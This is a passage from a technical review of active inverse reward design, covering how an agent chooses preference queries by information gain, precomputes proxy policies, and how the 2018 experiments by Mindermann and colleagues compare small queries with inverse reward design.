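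Bıyık and colleagues conclude that maximising information gain leads to easy questions, and users in their study did rate the questions as easier. But in the flight example, the most informative query, {B, C}, also has the noisiest answers of the three pairs, and an Alice who minds red-eyes would answer it wrongly 38% of the time. {A, C} is much easier but about a third as informative. Maximising information gain can therefore select a hard question when the hypotheses disagree enough about the answer. The noise term also covers only the difficulty that the choice model predicts, which depends on the difference in reward. Mindermann and colleagues point out that a comparison can also be difficult when two poor behaviours differ in many respects at once, some favouring one and some the other. Their formula would treat such a comparison as easy whenever the total rewards were far apart.

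Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that near-ties are the pairs an agent should ask about. Their goal is instead to learn which of two responses people prefer for every pair in a collection, so the pairs that matter are those for which the direction of the preference is still open. They criticise methods that use only the width of the uncertainty about a pair. In the flight example, the advantage of A over C is either $6 or $3, and the advantage of B over C is either $2 or −$1. Both ranges are three dollars wide, so width alone doesn't distinguish them, but only the second contains zero. Information gain also favours {B, C} here, so the two approaches disagree less than their advice on near-ties suggests. They differ when the agent is already nearly certain that two options are almost equal. Another answer then gives it little information about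 the weights, but may still settle which option is slightly better.

### From one question to the next

The criterion measures the value of a single answer. Ideally, the agent would plan the whole series of up to 20 queries, allowing for every answer Alice might give, but this problem is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method is known. AIRD therefore picks the best query for the current round, updates the belief and starts again.

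How many extra questions this short-sightedness leads to depends on the noise in the answers. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, cite a result for questions that are always answered correctly. Choosing each question by information gain then takes, on average, at most ln(1/p) + 1 times as many questions as the best strategy, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For a million equally likely hypotheses, the factor is about 15. With noisy answers, they construct cases with n hypotheses in which this greedy approach needs on the order of n / log n times as many questions as the best strategy. Looking one step ahead undervalues questions that help only in combination, as Boutilier also found in preference elicitation. They propose a different criterion, which scores questions by how well they separate pairs of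 rival hypotheses, and prove that it keeps a logarithmic bound under noise.

According to a theorem by Bıyık and colleagues, choosing questions greedily by information gain yields 90% of the information in the best sequence if the greedy sequence has about 2.3 times as many questions. The proof treats the questions as a fixed set, whereas an adaptive agent chooses each question after receiving the previous answer. Two years later, Myers, Bıyık and colleagues wrote that adaptive selection by information gain is not necessarily within any constant factor of the best, and can do much worse in contrived cases. They used it anyway because it works well in practice. AIRD chooses its queries adaptively and its simulated users make mistakes, so the later statement applies to it.

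An agent can also use the gain to decide when to stop. Bıyık and colleagues subtract a cost from the gain of each question and end the session when every question's cost exceeds its gain. Suppose each question has a cost of 0.05 bits for Alice's time. The first {B, C} query has a gain of 0.093 bits. If she chooses C, asking again has a gain of 0.078 bits. After a second C, a third round would have a gain of only 0.049 bits, so the program stops with a belief of 84.3%. The difficulty is deciding how many bits Alice's time should count for.

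An informative answer may not improve any decision, as the search with two nonstop flights showed. *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) calls information gain the state-of-the-art criterion but shows that it wastes questions on distinctions that don't affect the task. Choosing queries by how much their answers are expected to improve the decision addresses this weakness directly.

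*Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) finds that an active method has little advantage over random selection on equal budgets when training language models on human preferences. The active method first looks for cases where the model is uncertain and then filters them by the estimated difference in reward. Random selection works better in this setting than it would in AIRD, because the candidates come from a capable pretrained model and most of them are already worth comparing. Among Alice's flights, by contrast, one of the three pairs is worthless and another gives barely a third of the best pair's information.

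### Building the list one option at a time

The agent still has to find the query with the highest gain. It draws each query's options from the proxy pool, and a pool of 100 proxies allows 75,287,520 different five-option queries. To evaluate them all with 5,000 sampled hypotheses each, the agent would have to compute about 1.9 trillion answer probabilities before every question.

Mindermann and colleagues instead build the list greedily. The agent picks the first proxy at random. It then tries adding each proxy in the pool, computes the information gain of the resulting list, and keeps the one that gives the highest gain. It repeats this step until the list is long enough. Building a list of five takes four additions with about 100 trials each, or roughly 400 evaluations and at most 10 million answer probabilities.

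Because the method starts with a random option and never removes one, a bad start can prevent it from finding the best query. Suppose it is choosing a pair of flights and starts with A. Adding B gains nothing and adding C gains 0.034 bits, so it chooses {A, C}. If it had started with B or C, it would have found the best pair, {B, C}. With one proxy per flight, it therefore misses the best pair one time in three, and then gets 37% of the information that pair would have given.

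The paper gives no guarantee that the greedy list is close to the best one, and the usual mathematical guarantee does not apply. That guarantee covers quantities that never fall as a set grows and that have diminishing returns, a property called submodularity. *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2012) shows that information gain can lack diminishing returns even in a simple case. When two coins are tossed, seeing one gives no information about whether they differ, but seeing both settles it, so the second coin adds more information than the first. The same happens with options in a query. A list with one option gives no information, so C adds nothing to an empty list, but it adds 0.093 bits to a list that contains B.

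Query options also break the first condition. Seeing an extra coin never hurts, because it can be ignored, but an extra option changes the question. In the table, adding A to {B, C} lowers the gain from 0.093 to 0.031 bits. So if the list length is fixed, the agent may have to ask a worse question than it could with a shorter list. The case for the greedy method is experimental. Mindermann and colleagues found that it did about as well as a search through 10,000 random queries.

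The printed algorithm starts with one random option and then runs the adding step K times, which can produce K + 1 options, although the text gives K as the maximum size. The pseudocode also lets the agent add an option that is already on the list, which leaves the list unchanged. In the example of Alice's flights, this hides the extra step. With K = 2 and a start from A, the first step gives {A, C}. In the second, adding B would lower the gain from 0.034 to 0.031, so the program re-adds a flight already on the list and still asks about two. In general, though, the loop would produce lists of six when the experimenters asked for five, using 500 evaluations instead of 400. The extra step is probably a mistake in the pseudocode. *Risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, a later project that reused the AIRD code, describes a related selection method that starts with an empty list and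 adds options only while the list is shorter than the chosen size.

The dependence on the starting option takes little computation to fix. For pairs, the agent has little need for a greedy search, since a pool of 100 options contains only 4,950 pairs. For lists of five, it could run the greedy search once from each of the 100 options and keep the best result. This would take about 40,000 evaluations, compared with about 75 million possible lists, and in the flight example it would always find {B, C}. The agent could also avoid overly long lists by stopping the search when every new option would lower the gain. All these evaluations are quick only if the agent already knows how each proxy in the pool behaves.

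## Plans computed before the conversation starts

Active inverse reward design computes a plan for every reward function in the proxy pool before the first question. It then looks up the stored behaviour to choose queries and learn from the answers.

### What the agent stores

In the experiments by Mindermann and colleagues, each proxy has 20 weights between −9 and 9, and the agent draws 100 proxies uniformly at random. It plans for each one and saves a sample of trajectories. If all rewards are linear, it can reduce each sample to its feature expectations. Alice's ticket program would store three numbers per flight, for price, stops and red-eye: (7, 0, 1) for A, (6, 1, 1) for B and (8, 1, 0) for C. It could then score the flights under any number of hypotheses without searching again.

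Feature averages are not enough when the hypotheses contain interactions between features. Suppose Alice particularly dislikes trips that combine a stop with an overnight leg, and one proxy makes the program choose with equal probability between a nonstop red-eye and a one-stop daytime flight. Its purchases average 0.5 stops and 0.5 red-eyes, and multiplying those averages gives 0.25, as if a quarter of the trips had both, when none do. The agent therefore has to compute the product for each stored trajectory before averaging. With 20 features and all their squares and pairwise products, it needs 230 averages but only one plan for each proxy.

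| Stage | Work | New plans |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first question | Draw the pool, plan for each proxy, store the behaviour | 100 |
| During the conversation | Choose queries, show stored behaviour, update the belief | 0 |
| Afterwards | Act on the belief in a new environment | 1 per environment |

The stored plans don't help in the last stage, because Alice's next search will have different flights. The agent has to make a new plan, using the mean of its belief. To measure progress, Mindermann and colleagues made such plans for 100 test environments after each of 20 answers. That took 2,000 plans per run, twenty times as many as the pool needed, but an agent in use would plan only for the environments it entered.

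### The cost in numbers

The main calculation during the conversation is scoring each pooled behaviour under each hypothesis. Each score takes one multiplication and one addition for each of the 20 features. The figures below are calculated from the paper's settings, not measured, and assume linear rewards and single-precision numbers (4 bytes each).

| Task | Scores needed | Multiply-adds | Memory |
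|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a query, using 5,000 sampled hypotheses and 100 proxies | 500,000 | 10 million | 2 MB |
| Update 1,000,000 hypotheses after a five-option query | 5 million | 100 million | 20 MB |
| Score all 1,000,000 hypotheses on all 100 proxies | 100 million | 2 billion | 400 MB |

An ordinary computer can hold the full table of 100 million scores. If the agent computes the table in advance, each later update only requires reading five columns, taking exponentials and dividing. The agent can also compute columns only when an answer requires them. Twenty queries with five options each show at most 100 different proxies, so this takes no more than the same 2 billion steps in total and uses much less memory at any one time. The feature expectations are only 2,000 numbers, or 8 kilobytes.

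In the paper's own test environments, planning is a small part of the computation. One is a 10 × 10 grid with four possible moves and a horizon of 20 steps, so a plan requires about 8,000 action values and the whole pool about 800,000, which is tiny compared with 2 billion. Storing plans is useful when each one is slow to compute. If a plan took one minute, preparing the pool would take 100 minutes, but the user would not have to be there. An agent that drew 100 new candidates for every question would make the user wait 100 minutes each time, or more than 33 hours over 20 questions.

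### Ordinary IRD can store plans too

Mindermann and colleagues compared small queries with exact IRD in a smaller test, with 10,000 hypotheses that also served as the proxies. Exact IRD requires a plan for every available proxy, so it used 10,000 plans, a hundred times as many as the pool. With the million hypotheses of the main experiments and a proxy for each, it would require a million plans and a 4-terabyte table of a trillion scores.

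Both methods can store plans, so storage alone doesn't distinguish them. IRD can compute each proxy's behaviour once and reuse it for every hypothesis, as Mindermann and colleagues do. Its planning also may not keep anyone waiting, because the designer has already written her reward function. The 100-to-10,000 comparison spans two experiments, since the small queries in the reduced test also drew on all 10,000 proxies.

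Leaving out proxies changes the belief in IRD, because the normalising constant sums over everything the designer could have written. The sampled approximation by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues keeps the sum short, but its extra term requires planning the agent's behaviour with each hypothesis as its reward, so scoring a million hypotheses would again take a million plans. In AIRD, the sum covers only the options Alice saw, so a smaller pool of proxies restricts which questions the agent can ask, but the update from each answer remains exact.

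### Why a small pool can be enough

Many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, which is a well-known obstacle in inverse reinforcement learning. Mindermann and colleagues point out that this is an advantage here, because the agent can discard most proxies and still keep most of the possible behaviours.

Alice's search has three flights, so a pool can produce at most three different purchases. If the program draws all three weights uniformly between −9 and 9, about 25% of proxies lead to buying flight A, 36% to buying B and 39% to buying C. Some proxies reward a high price, which no traveller wants, but Alice can still compare the purchases. The program can ask the most informative question, {B, C}, only if the pool has at least one proxy for each of those two flights. A proxy for B, C or both is missing from 19% of pools of five, about 2% of pools of ten, and fewer than one in 5,000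 pools of twenty.

The flight experiments in the paper used searches with 100 flights. If each proxy always leads to one purchase, a pool of 100 proxies produces at most about 63 different flights on average, because some proxies will choose the same one. This is still plenty for learning 20 weights. Each comparison depends on the differences between two flights' features, and 21 flights are enough for those differences to cover all 20 dimensions, unless the features happen to lie in a lower-dimensional space. Sixty-three flights allow 1,953 pairs.

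The true reward doesn't need to be in the pool either. A pool of the three earlier proxies doesn't contain Alice's true weights of (−1, −5, −3), but her choice of C over B still raises the probability of the hypothesis with those weights. When the program later buys a ticket, it can use reward functions outside the pool.

### When the pool lacks the right behaviour

Uniform sampling easily finds common behaviours but often misses rare ones. If one proxy in a thousand produces a behaviour, a pool of 100 has less than a 10% chance of containing it, and the agent would need about 3,000 proxies for a 95% chance. This matters when only the rare behaviour would reveal a preference. If Alice's program had proxies for flights A and B but none for C, no number of questions would teach it her preference about red-eyes, because A and B are both overnight flights.

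An agent can detect a problem if every available query has almost no expected information gain while its belief is still uncertain. It could then draw more proxies. With a million hypotheses, each new proxy requires computing one plan and at most 20 million multiply-adds. But the same thing happens when no behaviour possible in the training environment would distinguish the hypotheses, and in that case more proxies don't help.

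The stored plans also become outdated when the environment changes. If someone moves a wall in a robot's training map, the agent has to recompute the feature expectations of every route the wall affects, and perhaps the routes themselves. It can keep its belief about the weights, because that belief concerns what the user wants and not how to achieve it.

In *CRED*, Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026) vary the environment as part of their method. Before each question, their robot samples reward functions from its current belief, plans trajectories for a varied selection of them and finds the pair with the highest information gain. It repeats this for many versions of the environment, for example with different road surfaces, and shows the user the best pair overall. They criticise methods that choose from trajectories generated in advance because those trajectories may not include rare but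 informative cases.

Under the program's belief, a red-eye costs Alice either nothing or $3, and flight A is the best purchase in both cases. Sampling reward functions from that belief, as *CRED* does, would therefore produce A twice, and the comparison would be useless. A uniformly drawn pool contains B and C because some of its proxies are clearly wrong about Alice. *CRED* would have to change the search, for instance by removing A. The two hypotheses would then lead to different purchases, B and C, and the program would arrive at the same question.

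In simulations with ten users, *CRED*'s estimated rewards had a final correlation with the true ones of 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying a cup over a table and 0.906 for making deliveries. In a study with 25 people who answered six questions per task, the median correlation on the delivery task was 0.78, compared with 0.57 for pre-generated trajectories in randomly varied environments. On the table task it was 0.97 against 0.75, but this difference was not statistically significant. The pre-generated trajectories came from random behaviour, whereas each plan in an AIRD pool is the best one for some reward function, so the study doesn't show that computing new plans for each question beats using an AIRD pool. Tung and colleagues acknowledge the amount of computation required, since every question involves a search over environments, each of which requires a search over trajectories.

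### Storing every policy that could be best

A more systematic alternative to random sampling is to look for all the policies that could turn out to be best. *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies* (Regan and Boutilier, 2010) calls a policy nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward function that is still possible. Suppose all the possible reward functions for Alice penalize higher prices, and the search also includes a $7 red-eye with one stop. Flight B is $1 cheaper and otherwise identical, so the new flight is dominated and Alice's program can ignore it when deciding what to buy.

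Their algorithm starts by storing the best policy for an arbitrary reward function. It takes each stored policy, changes the action in a single state, and uses linear programming to look for a possible reward function under which the changed policy beats every stored policy. If it finds one, it computes the best policy for that reward function and stores it. The set is complete when this search fails for every single-state change to every stored policy.

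The size of the complete set depends mostly on the number of reward dimensions, meaning the number of separate values that define the reward. In problems with two reward attributes, going from 4 states to 64 increased the average from about 3 policies to 11. With 64 states throughout, adding reward dimensions had a far larger effect:

| Reward dimensions | Average number of nondominated policies | Average computing time |
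|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 second |
| 4 | 10 | 5 seconds |
| 6 | 760 | 20 minutes |
| 8 | 6,116 | 22 hours |

A random pool of 100 would consist almost entirely of duplicates in the first case and would contain less than 2% of the policies in the last. Such gaps matter less for AIRD than for Regan and Boutilier, who look for a policy with the smallest worst-case regret and need to know the best alternative under each reward function to compute that regret. AIRD only needs behaviours whose comparison is informative. Even the dominated flight in Alice's search could be useful in a query, since comparing it with flight C would show whether she would pay $1 more to avoid a red-eye.

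The extra work yields a guarantee on worst-case regret. Let ε be the largest amount by which the best stored policy can fall short of the best policy overall, under any possible reward function. Planning with the stored set then gives a policy whose worst-case regret is at most 2ε above the minimum. A uniformly drawn proxy pool has no comparable bound. A partial set can be accurate enough. In problems with 256 states and six reward dimensions, the first 500 policies took less than two hours to find and brought the relative error in the computed regret below 2%.

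In *Robust Online Optimization of Reward-uncertain MDPs*, Regan and Boutilier later used the time the user spends thinking to improve the stored set of policies. Each answer rules out some reward functions, so a stored policy may no longer be best for any that remain. The program deletes such policies and spends ten seconds per question finding better ones. They tested this on a system that prompts people with dementia through tasks such as washing their hands, where a caregiver's answers determine the reward. The store held fewer than 5% of the nondominated policies, so each regret calculation took at most a second.

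With a fixed store, the guaranteed limit on regret stopped falling after about 40 questions, at roughly 18% of its initial value. With the updated store, the limit fell to 20% of its initial value after 12 questions, compared with almost 35 for the fixed store, and the program found the optimal policy after about 60. An AIRD pool might not stall at the same level, because part of the 18% is the error of the store itself, and AIRD computes a new plan when it acts. But AIRD could use the waiting time in the same way and add proxies that separate the remaining hypotheses. Deleting policies is harder to justify in AIRD, because answers from a user who makes mistakes never rule out a hypothesis completely.

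### Storing the questions

AIRD computes behaviours in advance, whereas Boutilier's program computes a strategy for asking questions. Before the conversation starts, his program trains a function on a large number of simulated beliefs about the user. For any such belief, the function estimates the long-term value of each question, including the value of later questions. In an example with four outcomes and six possible decisions, the main part of the training took 3.3 hours on a personal computer of the time, and choosing a question afterwards took a few hundredths of a second. With 20 outcomes and 30 decisions, the main part of the training took about 38 hours, with 240,000 steps of 0.57 seconds each.

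The approach can find sequences of questions that are useful only together, which AIRD's one-step criterion undervalues. But the learned function is an approximation, and Boutilier reports that the program frequently got stuck in loops or asked nonsensical questions. AIRD is less prone to such errors because it calculates the information gain from the current belief and the stored behaviour each time.

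*Preference Construction* (2025) argues against preparing a questioning strategy for every situation, since a program will encounter only a few of the possible beliefs with any given person. It recommends simulating sequences of questions from the current belief instead. AIRD falls between the two approaches. It computes behaviour in advance, which is the same for every user in that environment, but chooses each question based on the user's answers so far. The two kinds of preparation could also be combined, with a learned questioning strategy choosing among the options in a proxy pool.

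### Recordings and pretrained policies

One hundred plans can be too many when an agent has to learn each policy by trial and error in a simulator, because every proxy requires a separate training run. The runs are independent, so a hundred computers could share them, but this wouldn't reduce the total computation. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues already called explicit planning a bottleneck for IRD and suggested approximate planners as a way around it.

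Queries built from recorded behaviour need no planning. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) take short segments from existing recordings and ask people which of two they prefer. This requires no simulator and no new robot movements, although the agent must still train a policy from the recordings afterwards. In one simple maze, choosing questions by the disagreement among several reward models produced a policy with 93.5% of the performance achieved with the true reward, compared with 78.2% for random questions. In a pilot study, six people each answered 100 random questions, which then served as the pool for active selection. Combining all their answers gave better results than most of the individual sets. Shin and colleagues suspect that the individual pools were too small, but the combined set also contained more people's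 judgements, so either could explain the improvement.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) also selects each question from a fixed pool of comparisons. Its reward model is a neural network with too many parameters to compute an exact belief over them, so the method keeps a belief over how they vary along a much smaller number of directions.

Behaviour foundation models could replace the pool with a single large training run. These networks learn a family of policies in advance, one for each list of feature weights. Many also predict each policy's successor features, which are its future feature totals with later steps counting for less. These play the same role as AIRD's stored feature expectations, and multiplying them by a reward's weights gives the policy's value under that reward. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models*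 (Rupf, Bagatella and colleagues, 2025) uses such a model to identify an unknown reward function within a few episodes. At each step, the agent compares 128 candidate weight lists, using one network pass for each and no new planning. It receives a numerical reward after every step, which is much more information than a user gives by choosing between options, so the result does not show how well the approach would work with discrete queries.

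The policy the model retrieves for a reward function is often not the best one in the family. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (Tu, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) traces this to the usual method of fitting the weights, which reproduces the reward as closely as possible on average but can misjudge the few states with the highest reward. Choosing the weights differently, with the same pretrained policies, increased the success rate in one maze from 77.5% to 88.8%.

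This flaw would do less harm in AIRD, where the options don't have to be optimal for anything. If a proxy leads to a clumsy route, Alice can still compare it with another route, and her answer is informative as long as the stored feature totals match what she saw. The agent could ensure this by running each policy and measuring the totals instead of relying on the network's predictions. Like the proxy pool, though, these models generally apply to a single environment. *Zero-Shot Off-Policy Learning* (2026) defines them for a fixed decision process, and *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) cites work from 2025 that has begun to extend them to changing dynamics.

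## Experiments: small active queries against inverse reward design

Mindermann and colleagues tested AIRD in 2018 with simulated users in two small artificial worlds. Their experiments remain the main evidence that a series of small queries teaches an agent more than IRD does. They published graphs of the results but no table of values, and in the text they mostly state which method did better and at what point.

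### Two simulated worlds

In the flight task, the agent sees 100 flights and buys one, which ends the episode. Each flight has 20 features whose values are random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so they don't represent real attributes such as price or number of stops. The agent learns from one set of flights and is then tested on 100 new sets with the same true reward.

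The navigation task, called Chilly World, is a 10 × 10 grid with 20 randomly placed objects. Some objects are hot and worth approaching, others are cold and worth avoiding, and the true reward consists of their temperatures. The features of a cell are its distances from the 20 objects. Each free cell becomes a wall with probability 0.3, so the agent sometimes has to take a detour, and the best spot may not be worth reaching if the route passes too many cold objects. A test map moves the objects but keeps their temperatures, so an agent that has learned only where to go on the training map won't know where to go on the test map.

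All 20 features vary in both training and the tests, so the experiments measure how well an agent learns trade-offs between features it has already seen. Lavaland instead tested how a robot copes with terrain that was missing from its training map.

In each run of the comparisons between discrete queries and IRD, the program picks the true reward at random from the set of hypotheses. It then answers 20 queries using the IRD choice model with β = 0.5, the value the agent also assumes.

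A β of 0.5 made Alice err often because her flights differed by only a few dollars. In the flight task, a user with the same β would pick the worse of two randomly drawn flights only about 3% of the time. With 20 weights between −9 and 9, the true rewards of two such flights differ by about 26 on average. In Chilly World, rewards add up over 20 steps, so two clearly different routes probably differ in reward by even more.

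### Regret and entropy

After each answer, the agent plans in all 100 test environments using the mean of its belief. The experimenters record the entropy of the belief and the average regret of those plans, called the test regret.

An agent can do well on entropy but badly on regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares ways for an agent to choose the states in which an expert shows it the right action. On a 10 × 10 grid with two possible starting positions, a method that chose states to reduce regret reached zero regret by the 50th step. A method that chose states to gain information about the reward did well on entropy but fell behind on regret. When the agent could start anywhere, the methods did about equally well on both measures, presumably because almost everything about the reward then mattered to some route. In one AIRD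 test, an agent wrongly assumed that the true reward was linear, so its hypotheses did not include the true reward, and it ended with low entropy and high regret.

### Random short lists against the full set

The first experiment tests the effect of the number of options per query, without active selection. The agent asks random queries with 2, 10 or 50 options. In the IRD condition, the user chooses from all 10,000 proxy rewards each time, and the same 10,000 functions serve as the hypotheses.

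On the first query, longer lists always did better, so IRD started ahead. Mindermann and colleagues report that it then fell behind the smaller queries "after as few as five queries". They also report that small queries reduced both entropy and regret to nearly zero in the flight task, but they don't claim this for Chilly World.

A rough calculation for the flight task shows why the leading method changes. It assumes that the user never errs and that the true weights can take any values, so the agent cannot find them by eliminating candidates from a list of 10,000. The table shows how closely the agent's mean weights would match the true weights (1 is a perfect match) and how much of the initial regret would remain.

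| Answers so far | Match with the true weights | Regret remaining |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% |
| One choice from all 100 flights | about 0.5 | about 50% |
| 5 choices between random pairs | 0.39 | 61% |
| 10 choices between random pairs | 0.53 | 47% |
| 20 choices between random pairs | 0.70 | 30% |

The agent learns which of 100 flights is best from a single choice over the full set, which is more useful than five answers about pairs. But a user who makes no mistakes would give the same answer in every later round, so the second row never improves, and the pairs catch up after about ten answers. Longer random lists should overtake the full set sooner because each answer gives more information, so the early crossover in the experiment probably came from lists of 10 or 50.

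Repeating the full choice does teach the agent something if the user makes mistakes. In the earlier search with three flights, the program was unsure whether a red-eye costs Alice nothing or $3. Suppose it costs her $3. At β = 0.5, 20 choices from all three flights would typically raise the program's belief in the penalty from 50% to about 90%, and 20 choices between B and C would raise it to 99.6%. At β = 2, when she rarely errs, 20 choices from all three would typically raise it only to about 56%, while a single choice between B and C would raise it to about 96%. Repeating the full choice is therefore nearly useless with a reliable user, and the simulated users in the flight task were very reliable. The margin over repeated IRD would be smaller with users who often make mistakes, provided the agent knows how often.

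### Active selection

The second experiment fixes the list at five options, with a million hypotheses and a pool of 100 proxies. It compares greedy selection by expected information gain with random queries, IRD, and a search that scores 10,000 random queries and asks the best one.

Greedy selection clearly beat random queries and IRD, and its advantage over random queries grew as the session went on. Mindermann and colleagues suggest that a random query is unlikely to reduce the little uncertainty that remains late in a session. Among Alice's three flights, a random pair gives 0.042 bits of information on average, and the best pair gives 0.093. With 20 weights to learn and most of them already known, a random query should fall even further short of the best one.

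The greedy method also matched the search over 10,000 random queries. This is good evidence that the greedy method loses little performance, but the best of 10,000 random queries would on average rank only around 7,500th among all possible five-option queries. Nobody knows how much better the top-ranked queries are.

The IRD result in this experiment is harder to interpret because Mindermann and colleagues don't specify which proxies the simulated designer could choose from. They gave IRD the full set "in this experiment only", but that refers to the test of list lengths. If the designer chose from the pool of 100 here, IRD and AIRD drew on the same behaviours, and the gap between them comes from asking about all of them at once. Either way, IRD remained too uncertain about the true reward to do well in new environments.

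### What a longer list costs

A third experiment measures cumulative regret, the sum of the test regrets after each query. This measure favors methods that learn early. For example, an agent with regrets of 6, 5, 4, 4 and 4 has the same total, 23, as one with regrets of 10, 8, 4, 1 and 0, although only the second has learned to act perfectly.

With actively chosen queries, longer lists substantially reduced the total. One version of the paper reports this for linear true rewards and lists of up to 10 options, and another reports it for nonlinear true rewards. This fits the first experiment, where the agent learned faster at the start with longer lists. The disadvantage of a very long list appears later, when the agent needs to compare suboptimal behaviours.

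The measure charges the same price for every answer, however many behaviours the user had to look at. Counting behaviours instead gives a different picture:

| Options per query | Maximum bits per answer | Behaviours viewed in 20 queries | Maximum bits per behaviour viewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 40 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 2.3 | 100 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 200 | 0.33 |
| 50 | 5.6 | 1,000 | 0.11 |

If viewing the options takes most of the user's time, lists of two to five make the best use of that time, and a list of 50 makes poor use of it. If the main burden is being interrupted, longer lists make more sense.

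Mindermann and colleagues say they "unrealistically assumed" that users answer equally well when lists are longer. A few mistakes on longer lists would cancel their benefit. Suppose a user answers five-option queries perfectly but picks a wrong option at random in 13.5% of ten-option queries. An answer to either type of query would then carry at most 2.3 bits, even if the agent knew the error rate exactly. The experiments do not measure how quickly people's accuracy falls as a list grows, so they do not show which length is best for a person.

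### Is the comparison with IRD fair?

Running IRD 20 times on the same training environment is artificial, and Mindermann and colleagues say they did so only to show how it converges. If a real designer were asked 20 times for her best reward function, she would give the same one each time, and the repeated answers would not be independent evidence. The simulated designer makes a new choice each time, so its occasional mistakes provide extra information.

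Small queries still do better than a single IRD choice, a comparison that avoids this problem. When an agent's model of the user is right, further answers lower its regret on average. IRD should then have done better with five answers than with one, and the small queries beat it even then. The experiment supports the claim that a designer's final reward function leaves uncertainty that a few well-chosen comparisons can remove.

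The AIRD experiments do not show that small queries are the best use of a designer's time. A designer willing to write several reward functions could write each one for a different environment. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* uses this approach for a simulated car that has to merge into the left lane. After the designer writes each reward function, the system looks for the traffic scene in which the next one should be most informative. With simulated designers, these scenes led to lower regret than random scenes or scenes with the closest cars and obstacles. In a study with 14 robotics experts from the authors' institution, the chosen scenes also led to the fewest violations of seven criteria, such as avoiding collisions and staying on the road. This is a stronger form of repeated IRD than the one in the AIRD experiments, and no test has compared it with AIRD.

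In the AIRD graphs, one IRD choice and one small query each count as one step, but designers usually arrive at a reward function through many rounds of trial and error, while picking the better of two purchases takes moments. IRD's lead on the first query would shrink, and perhaps disappear, if the graphs measured the user's time instead.

An agent could also combine the two approaches by starting with the reward function the designer has already written and then asking small queries. Mindermann and colleagues suggest starting with large queries and moving to small ones. In the results, the full choice did best at first and the short lists did best later, so this is the obvious thing to try, but the experiments do not include it.

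#### The choice of planner

The AIRD experiments used the mean of the belief for planning with every method. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had planned for the worst case in Lavaland, so the AIRD experiments may have deprived IRD of its main advantage.

This objection fails for average regret. In these comparisons, the simulation draws the true reward from the agent's own prior and generates answers from the agent's own model, so the agent's belief is correct by construction. The plan that is best for the mean reward therefore earns more true reward on average than a cautious plan would. Caution could still prevent rare disasters, which might not show up in an average over 100 test environments. The experiments show that IRD leaves an agent with more regret on average, but not which method is safer in the worst case.

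#### A user who fits the model

The agent has the exact formula for the simulated user's mistakes, including the value of β. This affects the absolute results more than the comparison between list lengths, because every method has the same advantage. Active selection depends on this more than random selection does, because it uses the formula both to choose questions and to interpret answers.

Mindermann and colleagues report that most of their settings had little or moderate effect, but that β may need tuning for each application. A β that is too low slows learning, and one that is too high makes the agent treat each answer as stronger evidence than it is. They also expect people to choose more accurately from a short list than from a huge set of reward functions. If they are right, a simulation that uses the same β for both understates how much a short list helps. They list this as a question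 for user studies.

#### A true reward on the list

In the comparisons between discrete queries and IRD, the true reward was one of the hypotheses, which explains much of the fall in regret to nearly zero. In the calculation above, where the weights could take any values, 20 perfect answers about random pairs still left 30% of the regret. With only 10,000 candidates, 20 such answers would usually rule out all but the right one, leaving no regret.

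The million hypotheses also cover the possible rewards only sparsely. Picking out one of them takes 19.9 bits, or about one bit for each of the 20 weights, which is enough to specify a weight's sign but not its size. A new true reward drawn at random would have a correlation of only about 0.84 with its closest match among the million. An agent that settled on that match would lose about 16% of what the best flight offers over a random one. The finding that AIRD can fully recover the true reward depends on this limited set of hypotheses, but the ranking of the methods does not, since they all used the same set.

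#### Small worlds

Buying one of 100 flights involves no sequence of decisions. Mindermann and colleagues concede that AIRD and IRD are both "generally overkill" for such a problem, because many simpler methods of learning preferences exist. They used the flights as an illustration and did not compare AIRD with any of those methods. Chilly World does require planning, but a computer can do it instantly. The experiments show that comparing inferior options reveals preferences that the choice of the best option does not, but they leave open how large the benefit would be for a robot with thousands of possible behaviours, and whether a pool of 100 proxies would still be enough.

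### Work since 2018

Nobody appears to have repeated the comparison between small queries and IRD. The closest work is *risk averse batch active inverse reward design*, in which Panagiotis Liampas ran a modified version of the original code on a 12 × 12 grid as a baseline for a new method. AIRD came close to optimal performance after about 50 queries but never fully identified the true reward. Liampas chose queries with a method that needs less computation than the greedy search and included no IRD condition, so this result neither confirms nor contradicts the 2018 ranking.

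Other researchers have asked people to choose between reward functions by their results, without AIRD's belief update. In *ICPL* (2024), a language model writes six reward functions, and an agent is trained on each. A person watches videos of the six agents and picks the best and the worst. The language model uses those two choices to write the next six reward functions, for a total of five rounds. This takes 30 training runs, and the person waits for six of them before each choice. The method does not assign probabilities to hypotheses, so it cannot be used to test whether the most informative query is also the most useful one.

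## Choosing queries by their value for the decision

AIRD chooses queries by their expected information gain, which counts every bit of uncertainty about the true reward equally, but some bits matter far more than others to an agent's next decision. Suppose the true reward depends on two unknown bits, giving four equally likely hypotheses. A policy earns 10 for matching the first bit and 1 for matching the second. The agent can ask about one bit, and the user never makes mistakes.

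| Question | Information gained | Expected reward afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5.5 |
| What is the first bit? | 1 bit | 10.5 |
| What is the second bit? | 1 bit | 6 |

Both questions have the same information gain, but one improves the expected reward by 5 and the other by 0.5.

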